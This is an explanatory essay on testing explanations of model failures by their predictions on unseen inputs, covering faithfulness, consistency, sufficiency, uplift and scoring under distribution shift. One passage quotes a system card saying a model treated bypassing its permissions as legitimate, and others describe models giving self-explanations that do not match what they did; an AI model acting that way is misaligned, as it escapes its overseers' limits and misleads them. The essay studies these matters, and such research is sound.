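# Testing explanations of model failures by whether they predict new failures

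## What does an explanation of a model's failures claim?

A failure explanation is a claim about why, or in what circumstances, an AI model gives wrong or unwanted outputs. For example, engineers might conclude that a vision system misses pedestrians at night, or that a chatbot gives in whenever a user pushes back. People act on such claims, but they are hard to check because nobody can find the cause of an error just by inspecting the billions of numbers in a network. A correct explanation should help someone predict failures on inputs that weren't used to produce it, so one way to test an explanation is to check whether it does.

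Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) give a small example of this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They asked Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. One function in the script, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random fraction between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma answered 2 to 9. Because a language model's output varies between runs, the researchers sampled 30 responses, and 26 misstated the range. When they changed only the parameter names, to a and b, and sampled another 30, 1 response contained the mistake.

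Their explanation is that the names misled the model. Whoever wrote the function chose poor ones, since "max" is not the maximum, and Gemma tended to work through the arithmetic correctly and then contradict it in the summary. This sounds like a remark about 26 responses that already exist, but it commits its author to something about other prompts. If the names are to blame, then prompts that differ only in the names must come out differently, and until someone runs them nobody knows whether they do. CHIVE, the automated pipeline that found the case, ran several such prompts:

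| Change to the prompt | Responses that misstate the range |
|---|---|
| None (max, min) | 87% |
| Function shown alone, without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added on what max and min actually do | 73% |
| Parameters renamed upper, lower | 57% |
| Request to look for bugs | 43% |
| Parameters renamed range, offset | 20% |
| Only max renamed (a, min) | 17% |
| Parameters renamed multiplier, offset | 10% |
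| Only min renamed (max, offset) | 7% |
| Parameters renamed a, b | 3% |

Most of these results fit the explanation, though it had to become more exact, because either name alone does little harm and the two together cause the errors. The explanation also applies to cases outside the table, and it predicts that Gemma should make mistakes on a function pick(last, first) with the same arithmetic in another programming language. If Gemma doesn't, the explanation covers fewer cases than its wording suggests.

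### Errors, data and the inside of a network

Developers fit a model to training data, a large collection of examples that it learns its behaviour from. They usually keep some examples back, called held-out data, and count the model's errors on those, because a model can do well on its training examples just by memorising them. An error is an output that differs from the right answer or, if there is no single right answer, from what the developer wanted. Held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, which makes them in-distribution.

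When a model is deployed to real users and conditions, the kinds or proportions of its inputs tend to change, which is called distribution shift. For example, a detector trained on Californian street photographs might be used in a Norwegian winter. Inputs from outside the original distribution are called out-of-distribution. An explanation of a model's failures also has an original distribution, which is the set of failures its author examined. It can hold for new failures of the same kind and still be wrong elsewhere.

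Some explanations refer to a model's internal workings. An activation is a value that the network computes between its input and output. An attention head is a component that, at each position in a text, draws in information from other positions. Ablation means removing a component's contribution, or replacing it with a neutral value, to see what changes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to identify a property of the input, such as its language.

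### The forms an explanation takes

Explanations of model failures vary widely, but almost all of them can be rewritten as "the model fails when condition C holds", where "fails" means that it makes errors more often than it otherwise would. A claim in this form can be checked by finding new inputs that meet C and counting the errors, but the rewriting loses some of the original explanation's content.

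A description of a slice, which is a group of inputs that share a describable property, is already close to this form. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed people groups of photographs on which an object detector did badly and asked them to describe each group. Three participants who saw the same group all wrote, in effect, that the detector underperforms on broccoli on pizza. The researchers defined underperforming as accuracy on the slice falling short of accuracy on all photographs of that object by more than a set margin, which was 20 percentage points in their main analysis. Rewriting this description loses little because it doesn't include a cause. Melted cheese might hide the florets, or the detector might rely on other vegetables appearing beside broccoli.

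Explaining a failure as a shortcut, by contrast, also claims a cause, which is that the model relies on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that language models can tie the grammar of a question to its subject area. For example, the nonsense sentence "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" follows the grammatical pattern of "Where is Paris located?" and still draws the answer "France". In a controlled experiment, they trained OLMo-2 models further on a set of facts, giving each type of fact its own sentence pattern. The largest instruction-tuned model, with 13 billion parameters, then scored 94% when a fact came in its usual pattern and 40% when it came in a pattern from another subject. Substituting words of opposite meaning inside the usual pattern barely changed the score (93%),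 but scrambled sentences like the Paris one lowered it to 13%, so grammar alone was not enough to produce the answers.

Here C is "the question's grammar belongs to a different subject". This wording omits the model's successes, which the shortcut explains as much as it explains the errors. It also omits the shortcut's origin in the training data, and therefore the obvious remedy of varying the grammar within each subject.

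Highlighting methods mark the parts of an input that weighed most in the output, often as a heatmap over an image or a passage of text. If one of them marked "max" and "min" in Gemma's prompt, that would fit the explanation about misleading names. It would fit equally well with the fact that any reader needs the parameters to do the arithmetic, and after the renaming "a" and "b" might be marked just as strongly. The heatmap doesn't determine the condition C, so someone has to choose it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes up a similar, older criticism, that heatmaps help researchers build intuitions without giving them a claim they could prove wrong. Once someone has chosen a condition, it no longer records which parts of this particular input weighed most, which is the one thing the heatmap provided.

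A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour. One case study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, proposes a circuit behind a false attribution. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. The researchers propose that a group of internal features they label "can't answer" makes the model decline by default, and that features for familiar names suppress this default. In their account, Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress it even though the model did not have the answer. When the researchers weakened the features for familiar names, the "can't answer" features grew stronger and the model eventually refused. Their interventions had to be strong, which suggests to them that they have found only part of the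 mechanism.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states in plain words that the misfire can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. This condition is usable as C, but it leaves out the pathway, and with it the predictions about what ablating particular components would do. It also no longer ties "recognises" to activations that the researchers could measure, so a person has to guess from outside which names the model finds familiar.

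The randomNum explanation belongs to another type, in which an outside investigator states a cause in words. Here the investigator was a second language model that ran the experiments. The explanation converts easily, with C as "both parameters have names that suggest limits". The conversion loses the differences in degree shown in the table, where "upper" and "lower" do about two-thirds as much damage as "max" and "min".

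Other causes stated in words are harder to turn into testable predictions. Karvonen and colleagues quote a finding from a system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model's testing, that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". On its face, this describes the model's state at one moment. It reassures readers only because they take it to mean that the model would not have bypassed its permissions if it had regarded doing so as illegitimate. One could test that unstated conditional and leave out the description of what the model "viewed".

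Models also explain their own choices. Karvonen and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B, asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time and cited the show's fame in its written reasoning. Fame does not depend on the order of a list, so this explanation predicts the same choice wherever the title appears. Qwen chose the show in all 30 responses when its title came first, but in only 4 when it came last. The choice was odd rather than wrong, but a model's explanation of an error can be tested the same way.

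A model's account of its own behavior claims to report the procedure it used, but this claim can get overlooked. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, while Anthropic's tracing showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out the last digit. Both procedures give 95, so the answer doesn't show which one Claude used. Errors on other sums might, for instance if they were concentrated in sums that need a lot of carrying.

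### One failure or many, where or why

"The names misled it" can be a claim about one script or about how Gemma handles code in general. The table is good evidence for the first claim, which covers edited versions of one prompt. The second covers every function whose parameters have misleading names, and ten versions of one prompt are weak evidence for that. A general pattern also doesn't establish the cause of a single failure. A detector may be worse in snow and still have missed a particular snowy stop sign because a lorry was in front of it.

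Knowing where a model fails is also different from knowing why. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests four language models on 500 two-option questions about everyday situations, in which the prompt states the deciding fact. DeepSeek-chat got 36.4% wrong and Gemini 3.6%. The most troublesome question types included functional or diagnostic tests, where at least one model erred on 49 of 83 questions, and vehicle identifier checks, where at least one erred on 44 of 78. The paper proposes that models sometimes follow a conspicuous association and ignore the stated constraint. The counts are compatible with that, but they would look much the same if those questions were simply harder to read. One could distinguish these explanations by removing the tempting association, leaving the rest of the question unchanged, and checking whether the errors go away.

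*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes this kind of comparison for loose diagnoses such as "a tokenisation error". Tokenisation is the step that cuts text into chunks before the network processes it. Someone who blames it for a miscounted letter is predicting that the count should change if the same word is cut up differently. If the count stays wrong however the word is cut, the fault probably lies in a later step.

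### What people do with an explanation

For some purposes, it is enough to know reliably where a model fails. A company can then keep the model away from those inputs or collect more data like them. Repairing the model usually requires knowing the cause as well. Lee and colleagues cite a system that assesses knee osteoarthritis from X-rays by first predicting medical concepts and then basing its output on them. Its performance improved markedly once specialists could correct the predicted concepts. Lee and colleagues argue that debugging depends on claims that a test could disprove, because a benchmark score may reveal when a model fails without showing what to change.

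Johnson and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that is about to put a new object detector into self-driving cars. Its engineers look through groups of dash-cam photographs on which the detector makes many errors, and conclude that it fails on stop signs in snow. Based on this conclusion, the company might send cars to snowy regions to gather more photographs, or hold back the roll-out wherever it snows.

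Suppose the engineers are wrong and the detector does just as well in snow. The field tests would have been more useful on something else, and snowy towns would wait for the cars for no reason. The effort to improve performance in snow may even make the detector worse on other groups of images. The real cause of the failures would also remain. It could be low sun behind the sign, which happened to be common in the winter photographs the engineers looked at. Those photographs would all have fitted the snow explanation, and the cars would go first to the sunniest places, where the detector may fail more often.

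## When is such an explanation faithful?

The snow explanation would have convinced most people who looked at the engineers' photographs. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Software that learns to imitate human explanations will write plausible ones whether or not they reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds.

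They draw two rules from this for testing faithfulness. People shouldn't grade an explanation on how good it looks, because anyone who could recognize a faithful one by looking would already understand the model. The test also shouldn't rely on the right answers to the task, because people's ideas about what the model should do would then affect their judgement of what it did. Explanations of failures complicate the second rule slightly, since people need the right answer to decide that an output is an error, although they don't need it to find out what produced the output.

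### What the usual tests assume

Researchers can't directly compare an explanation with a model's "reasoning process", so they test for properties that they think a faithful explanation must have. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind these tests, without endorsing them.

Two models could make the same predictions while reasoning differently. For example, one could add by carrying the one and another by the method Anthropic traced in Claude, and they could still agree on every sum. This conflicts with the model assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method must be unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models with identical outputs.

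The prediction assumption applies the same idea to a single model. It holds that the model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation therefore looks suspect if it changes completely after a trivial change to the input that leaves the output the same. This test is better for catching unfaithful explanations than for confirming faithful ones, because confirmation would mean checking a huge number of inputs.

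Heatmaps depend on the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Under this assumption, researchers can test a heatmap by erasing the highlighted words and checking whether the output changes. Gemma's mistake with randomNum(max, min) violates the assumption. The error rate was originally 87%. Renaming only "max" cut it by 70 percentage points, and renaming only "min" cut it by 80. If the two names contributed independently, renaming both would cut the error rate by 150 points, which is impossible.

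Researchers had mostly used these assumptions to show that a method was not faithful, by finding a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that researchers would always be able to find one, because an explanation is simpler than the model and loses information, so on some inputs it won't match the model. If one mismatch were enough to reject an explanation, every explanation would be rejected. They propose asking instead how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and on which kinds of input.

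This suits failure explanations, which usually have exceptions, but it makes them harder to refute. Someone has to decide beforehand how many exceptions are too many, much as Johnson and colleagues did with their 20-point margin.

### Three readings of one explanation

Researchers also disagree about what makes an explanation faithful. Some require it to name parts whose removal changes the output, such as words in a prompt or components of a network. Others require it to give the same outputs as the model when someone applies it as a rule. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) takes a third view, that a faithful explanation should help an observer, either a person or another model, predict what the model will do on related inputs. This help can be measured as uplift, the gain in the observer's accuracy from having the explanation.

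One simple explanation is that the parameter name "max" misled Gemma. Renaming that one parameter got rid of most of the errors, which strongly supports this explanation.

Stated as a rule, the explanation is that Gemma errs when a parameter is called "max" and otherwise gets the range right. This rule matches about 68% of the responses to the nine edited prompts that Karvonen and colleagues ran. It does worst on the prompt with parameters "max" and "offset", where it implies that Gemma will err, but Gemma erred only 7% of the time. A rule that attributes the errors to the two names together matches about 79% of the responses, although those same prompts helped to shape it.

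The uplift depends on what the predictor already expects. Someone who expects Gemma to repeat its mistake on all nine prompts would be right about 36% of the time, and would gain 32 points from being told that "max" causes the mistake. Someone who expects any edit to fix the mistake would already be right 64% of the time and would gain only 4 points. A programmer who had suspected both names from the start would lose 11 points by believing the explanation.

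*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that disagreements like this are not just measurement error. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate, but many explanations don't specify exactly what they claim.

Suppose a film review contains "dull" and "tedious", and either word alone would make a classifier call the review negative. An explanation that highlights "dull" is correct if the highlight means that the word was enough for the output, but wrong if it means that the output depended on the word, because the review would still be classified as negative without it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that standard scores for these two meanings can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

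They advise looking at what the explanation is for. In the US, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the principal reasons, partly so that the applicant can see where the application fell short. That purpose helps settle which comparisons a test should make, though it leaves some choices open. By the same logic, a company that wants to keep a model away from inputs it will get wrong should care most about whether the explanation predicts those errors. An engineer about to delete a component should check whether removing it has the effect the explanation implies.

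An explanation can also be faithful by construction and still mislead an observer. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) examined systems in which one part selects words from a text and another part classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words are the classifier's only input, but the selector could compute the answer itself and encode it in the words' positions, for example by choosing early words for one answer and late words for the other.

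To see whether the positions carried such information, they trained a separate classifier on the positions alone. For one system that judged film reviews, the classifier correctly predicted the system's decision 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This doesn't prove that the system used the positions, but nothing in its design prevents this, and a person reading the highlighted words wouldn't suspect it.

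### Consistency and sufficiency

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines faithfulness with two probabilities. Let f(x) be the model's output for an input x, and let e(x) be the explanation of that output. Let x′ be another input, drawn at random from the inputs that arise in practice.

Consistency(x) = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) ]

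Sufficiency(x) = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) is also true of x′ ]

Consistency is the chance that an input with the same explanation gets the same output. Sufficiency is the chance that any input the explanation fits gets the same output, even if the system would explain that input differently. Suppose a system labels a photograph "savannah" and explains the label by the presence of a zebra. Consistency is then how often it gives that label to photographs it explains by a zebra. Sufficiency is how often it gives that label to all photographs that contain a zebra, including any it explains by a baobab tree. Averaging either measure over all inputs gives a score for the whole system.

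Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a model that uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model predicted the lower bracket for a 38-year-old farm worker, and a program called Anchors explained this with a short list of conditions that he met. Anchors gave the same list for 2,364 people in the test data, and the model put all of them in the lower bracket, so consistency was 1. But 7,438 people met the conditions, and the model put only 7,049 of them in the lower bracket, so sufficiency was 0.95. Anyone using the list as a rule would mispredict the model's output for the other 389. A stricter setting produced a longer list, which only 1,690 people met and which had a sufficiency of 0.98.

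To apply this to a failure explanation, let f record whether the model was right or wrong. For an input the model got wrong, the sufficiency of the explanation "the model fails when condition C holds" is the error rate among inputs that meet C.

That rate depends on which inputs the model receives. Suppose the stop-sign detector misses 90% of signs with low sun behind them and 5% of all others, and that snow makes no difference. If 80% of the engineers' snowy photographs have low sun, "It fails in snow" has a sufficiency of 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. In a cloudier town, where 10% of snowy photographs have low sun, the same explanation of the same detector has a sufficiency of 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. "It fails in low sun" scores 0.90 in both places, provided nothing else in the new town alters the detector's two miss rates.

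A measured value therefore applies only to the distribution of inputs it was measured on, and people who move a system to a new setting have to measure it again. Dasgupta and colleagues showed this by splitting the census records into two populations, one with most of the lower earners and the other with most of the higher earners. Of the four explanation methods they compared, Anchors had the highest consistency in the first population (0.93), while SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the features of the input, had the highest in the second (0.89). Someone who had tested the methods on only one population would have chosen a less consistent method for the other.

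An explanation can be tested only if it applies to more than one case, so consistency and sufficiency can be estimated only when explanations recur. Dasgupta and colleagues included a method that "explains" the classification of a film review by highlighting every word in it. By definition, its consistency and sufficiency are 1, because no other review contains exactly those words. Their estimates for both were 0, because the estimator assigns 0 to any explanation that appears only once.

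### Is prediction the right test?

This is also the main argument for judging explanations by what they predict. In the 2009 philosophy of science paper *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, Douglas traces the idea to Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. In 1948, they held that explanations and predictions have the same logical form, so an adequate explanation of an event could have been used to predict it. Most philosophers had abandoned this view by the late 1960s.

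Douglas doesn't want to bring it back, but she argues that generating new, testable predictions is what makes an explanation scientific. She contrasts this with accommodation, which means fitting evidence already known when the explanation was made. The snow explanation accommodated every photograph the engineers had, but with some imagination, people can usually find an explanation that fits a fixed set of failures.

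Lee and colleagues want claims about the inside of networks to meet three standards. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that the method finds the same mechanism on each run and after small disturbances. It should also be predictive, in the scientific sense of stating what will happen under specified conditions. (In machine learning, any output of a model is called a prediction.)

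They illustrate the need for prediction with an imaginary translation model. In its training data, all the men are doctors and all the doctors are men. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine article in Spanish could be responding to doctors or to men. Repeating the analysis on similar data would not show which, because both explanations would still fit. Telling them apart requires a sentence unlike the training data, such as one about a male nurse.

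Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. Attention maps, which show where a model's attention heads draw information from, fail all three. Probes are reproducible but are rated only "maybe" on the other two standards.

The main objection is that something can predict an event without explaining it. A falling barometer predicts rain but doesn't cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a flagpole. Anyone who knows the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun can calculate the pole's height, but the shadow doesn't explain the height.

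Jacovi and Goldberg imagined an AI version, a heatmap that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. A user who notices the pattern can predict every failure, even though the highlighted punctuation had nothing to do with any of them. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found a similar case in real networks, where attention patterns predicted which rule a model would follow even though some of them worked against that rule.

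A real cause can also predict very little. Suppose a smear on the lens raises the share of signs the detector misses from 2% to 6%. For any one photograph, smeared or clean, the best guess is still that the detector will find the sign. Knowing about the smear therefore doesn't make anyone's guesses more accurate, and the uplift is zero. And if low sun causes most of the misses, a list of smeared photographs will leave out most of the failures.

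Hempel's account of statistical explanation had the same difficulty, because it required an explanation to make the outcome highly probable. Wesley Salmon rejected that requirement. On his view, penicillin could help explain a patient's quick recovery even if only 20% of such patients recovered quickly. The smear is easier to handle, because a test that scores stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no guesses would detect its effect, given enough photographs.

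### Realists and instrumentalists

How damaging these cases are depends on what explanations are for, which philosophers of science have long disputed. Realists think the things a good theory describes exist and act in the world. Instrumentalists think the purpose of a theory is to predict what people can observe.

Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist. They want to infer how a model will respond to unseen inputs, and a pattern inside the network that helps them do this doesn't have to be the mechanism that produces the response. They point out that other sciences also rely on correlations, and that knocking out one part of a complicated system can disturb unrelated parts and give misleading results.

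Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a realist standard for explaining neural networks. Explanations must be falsifiable, causal and "ontic", which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) defines as referring to real entities within the model. An explanation can therefore predict well and still fail this standard, just as a barometer can predict the weather without causing it.

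Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a more practical case for causal evidence in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They distinguish evidence that two things go together, evidence that changing one changes the other, and evidence about what would have happened in a particular case. Each kind can justify claims that the kinds before it can't. For example, activations in one layer may predict that a model will refuse a request without causing the refusal, because something earlier in the network may produce both the activations and the refusal. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, and about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

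They also argue against accepting any explanation that works on a test task, because success on the task is informative about new situations only if it rules out other explanations that would do equally well on the task but fail elsewhere. This is a good argument against checking predictions only on familiar inputs. It is weaker against Li and colleagues, who chose test inputs that differ from the training data.

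The two sides also disagree less as the test inputs become more varied. A barometer stops predicting rain once someone tampers with it, and the snow explanation predicts wrongly for snowy signs under cloud. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many failures of interpretability research happen because the evidence fits several explanations equally well. It suggests, among other remedies, asking questions whose answers would differ between those explanations. A few dozen photographs taken in snow on overcast days might help the engineers choose between them, but a thousand more taken in winter sun would not.

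### What prediction leaves untested

Predicting failures on new inputs can test whether condition C identifies failures and how far it holds beyond the original examples. If some of the inputs are edited to change only one feature, the predictions can also test whether that feature affects whether the model fails.

Predicting a model's failures can't test a claim about its mechanism if a different mechanism would give the same outputs. Two networks that give the same answer to every addition problem will pass and fail the same predictive tests, even if only one of them carries digits. To tell them apart, researchers have to ablate components or trace activations and check predictions about what happens inside the networks.

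We may also be unable to tell what caused a particular failure, even in a case as well tested as Gemma's. Gemma still made the mistake in one of 30 responses with the harmless names a and b. At that rate, about one of the original 26 errors would have happened whatever the names were, and no prediction about error rates can identify which one.

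## How can prediction on unseen inputs test an explanation?

Predictions about error rates can't establish the cause of a single error, but they can test the explanation as a whole if the tester carries out the steps in the right order. Suppose a model answers questions about short documents. After reading a few dozen of its mistakes, an engineer concludes that it fails on questions containing negation words such as "not" or "never".

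### The steps of the test

The engineer first writes down the explanation so precisely that two people would apply it in the same way. She has to list the words that count as negation, define an error, and decide how much more often the model must err on questions containing those words for the explanation to pass. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) recommend making such choices, including scoring measures and baselines, before anyone sees a result, because people who choose later tend to pick whatever supports their conclusion.

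She then turns the explanation into predictions. Here she can use a simple rule, predicting an error if the question contains a listed word and a success otherwise. Explanations that need interpretation require a predictor, which is a person or another model that reads the explanation and guesses what the explained model will do. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, used GPT-4 as the predictor. It read ten earlier questions, with the explained model's answers and an explanation of each, and then estimated how likely the explained model was to answer yes to a new question.

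Next, she draws test inputs that played no part in producing the explanation. This excludes the mistakes she started from and any question she later uses to improve the explanation. If she looks at the test results and then adds "without" to her list, she needs new questions to test the longer list. The predictor also must not see the outcomes. Karvonen and colleagues barred their predictors from editing prompts or changing activations in the explained model, because the predictors could then have run the experiment instead of predicting its result.

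A researcher testing an explanation records her predictions before running the model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) shows a simple way to do this. The researchers wrote down 37 predictions and saved each one, with a digital fingerprint, in a private repository before the run it covered. No third party timestamped the predictions, so outsiders can't verify that they came first, and the researchers decline to call this preregistration. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a stricter method. That team registered its full protocol on 25 March 2026 and then applied it to six models that companies released later, so nobody could have seen the results before registration.

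Once the model has run, she scores her predictions against a baseline made without the explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor guesses twice about each new question, before and after reading the explanation, with all other information kept the same. Baselines can be strong. *FailureScope* (2026) predicts whether a model will fail a task from how other models did on it. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.74 when based on the majority of the other models and 0.88 when based on the most similar model. An explanation that only identifies questions that are hard for every model would add little to such a baseline.

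Finally, she repeats the test on shifted data, because two explanations can fit familiar inputs equally well, as the snow and low-sun explanations did. Verma and Gupta (2021), in *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations*, test explanations on altered versions of the original data. Mills and colleagues built a shift into their benchmark by writing scenarios with five interchangeable phrases and reserving some phrases for the test questions.

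### Scoring the negation example

Suppose the engineer tests her explanation on 10,000 new questions and the model gets 500 wrong, an error rate of 5%. Negation appears in 800 of the questions, and the model gets 200 of those wrong. It gets 300 of the other 9,200 wrong, or about 3.3%.

Her rule predicts an error on all 800 negation questions and a success on the rest. It is correct on 200 of the negation questions and 8,900 of the others, so its accuracy is 91%. Predicting success every time would give an accuracy of 95%. By raw accuracy, the explanation is worse than having no explanation, even though the model errs almost eight times as often on negation questions as on others.

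As with the smeared lens, the best guess is still that the model will succeed, because it gets even negation questions right more than half the time. When errors are rare, many true explanations will fail in this way, and high accuracy may show only that errors are rare. Hofman and colleagues give a similar example from social media. A model can be close to 100% accurate at predicting whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, because few posts do. Predictions of the number of re-posts accounted for only about 35% of the variation.

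Other measures answer more useful questions:

| Measure | Question it answers | "It fails on negation" |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | When the explanation predicts an error, how often does the model err? | 200 of 800, or 25% |
| Recall | What share of the model's errors does the explanation predict? | 200 of 500, or 40% |
| Lift | How many times more common are errors where the explanation predicts them than overall? | 25% ÷ 5% = 5 |
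| AUROC | How often does a random error get a higher risk score than a random success, counting ties as half? | 0.67 |
| Calibration | Do errors occur as often as the stated probabilities imply? | Yes, but only because the probabilities come from these same questions |
| Uplift | How much better does a predictor do with the explanation than without it? | −4 percentage points of accuracy |

Precision means little without the base rate. Verma and Gupta describe a rule that does no better than picking inputs at random, for a model that gives the same answer to 80% of its inputs. If the rule always predicts that answer, its precision is 80%, but its lift is 1. Recall has the opposite weakness, because "it fails on questions" would predict every error. (Johnson and colleagues compared slices by subtracting accuracies, where lift divides error rates.)

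A model can also do well on AUROC but poorly on calibration, or the reverse. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examined a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the tumours, so dividing every probability by 100 would not change it.

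The engineer can measure uplift more fairly by stating probabilities. Without the explanation, she would give every question a 5% chance of an error. With it, she gives negation questions 25% and the others 3.3%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a success. Lower is better, and her score improves by about 7%, from 0.0475 to 0.0440. Van Calster and colleagues call such a measure "proper" because no other probabilities score better on average than the true ones.

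None of these scores shows whether the explanation is useful. If the company checked every negation question by hand, it would make three needless checks for each error it caught and would still miss 300 errors. Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are.

### When negation becomes more common

Suppose the company now uses the model in a setting where 3,000 of 10,000 questions contain negation. If the error rates inside and outside the group stay the same, the expected number of errors is

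3,000 × 200/800 + 7,000 × 300/9,200 ≈ 750 + 228 = 978.

Errors would nearly double even though the model is no worse on either group. The higher overall error rate would reduce lift from 5 to about 2.6, so lifts from different settings aren't directly comparable.

Suppose that 2,500 errors occur instead. Luck is a poor explanation, since random variation would usually keep the count within about 110 of 978, even allowing for uncertainty in the original rates. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, set out a formula that splits a change in performance into two parts. The first comes from a different mix of inputs, and the second from different error rates on the same inputs. Applied to the two groups of questions, it gives

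2,500 − 500 = (978 − 500) + (2,500 − 978).

The larger share of negation questions accounts for 478 of the 2,000 extra errors. The other 1,522 come from higher error rates within the groups.

The engineer should first count the errors in each group separately. If the whole excess is in the negation group, the model now gets about 76% of those questions wrong. The errors are still where the explanation predicts, but they are much more frequent than it predicts. If the whole excess is among the other questions, their error rate is 25%, the same as for negation. Knowing that a question contains "not" would then not help her predict an error, and she would need to look for another cause.

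She also has to find out why the rates rose. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) point out that several causes can act at once, including poorer data quality, a different mix of inputs and a changed relationship between inputs and correct answers.

The new negation questions may simply be harder, for example because more of them contain double negatives. To check this, she can divide both sets of questions into finer types and compare error rates on the types that appear in both. If the rates match for each type, the new mix of types explains the rise in the error rate. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) similarly compares errors in two settings on a common mix of inputs.

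The standard for a right answer may also have changed, perhaps because the new customer marks answers more strictly. To find out, the same people could mark a sample of answers from each setting.

The fault could also be in the software that delivers the questions, which might be cutting documents short. She can test this by sending old questions with known answers through the new software. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to confuse faulty data with a real change in the population. Its example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening can fall because customers listen less, or because a failed link between two tables replaces their activity with zeros.

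Leest and colleagues tried a standard method that estimates the model's performance by reweighting old data to resemble the new inputs. Its estimate of the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was off by 0.01 when customers' behaviour had changed, but by 0.16 when the link between the tables had failed. In the second case, assuming no change would have been off by only 0.09.

Unmeasured changes can also make a forecast too optimistic. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) estimates how well language models will do on altered mathematics problems, adjusting only for the visible differences. The estimates were too high, especially where the alterations changed a problem's logic and not just details such as its numbers. The engineer's forecast of 978 errors could be too low for the same reason, because it adjusts only for how many questions contain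 negation.

### Predicting the exact wrong answer

So far, the engineer has predicted only whether the model will err. Some explanations also imply what the wrong answer will be. Suppose a document lists the orders of 12 dinner guests, 5 of whom ordered fish, and the question is how many did not. The right answer is 7. If the model ignores the word "not", it should answer 5. An answer of 6 would still fit the explanation "it fails on negation", but would count against "it ignores the word 'not'".

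An exact match is stronger evidence because there are many possible wrong answers, so a match is unlikely to happen by chance. It can still mislead if another explanation implies the same answer. A model that copies any number it finds in the document would also answer 5 if the text said "five guests chose fish". The engineer could avoid this by having the document list each guest's order without giving a total. With only two possible answers, predicting an error already determines which wrong answer the model will give, so an exact match adds no evidence. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking for exact wrong answers when testing circuits.

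### What can make the test misleading

An explanation can help a predictor just by revealing the model's answer. If it reads "the model overlooked 'not' and answered 5", anyone can predict the 5 without learning how the model would answer other questions. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) classify an explanation as leaking if a predictor can name the model's answer from the explanation alone, without seeing the input. They calculate how much the explanations improve prediction separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then average the two figures with equal weight.

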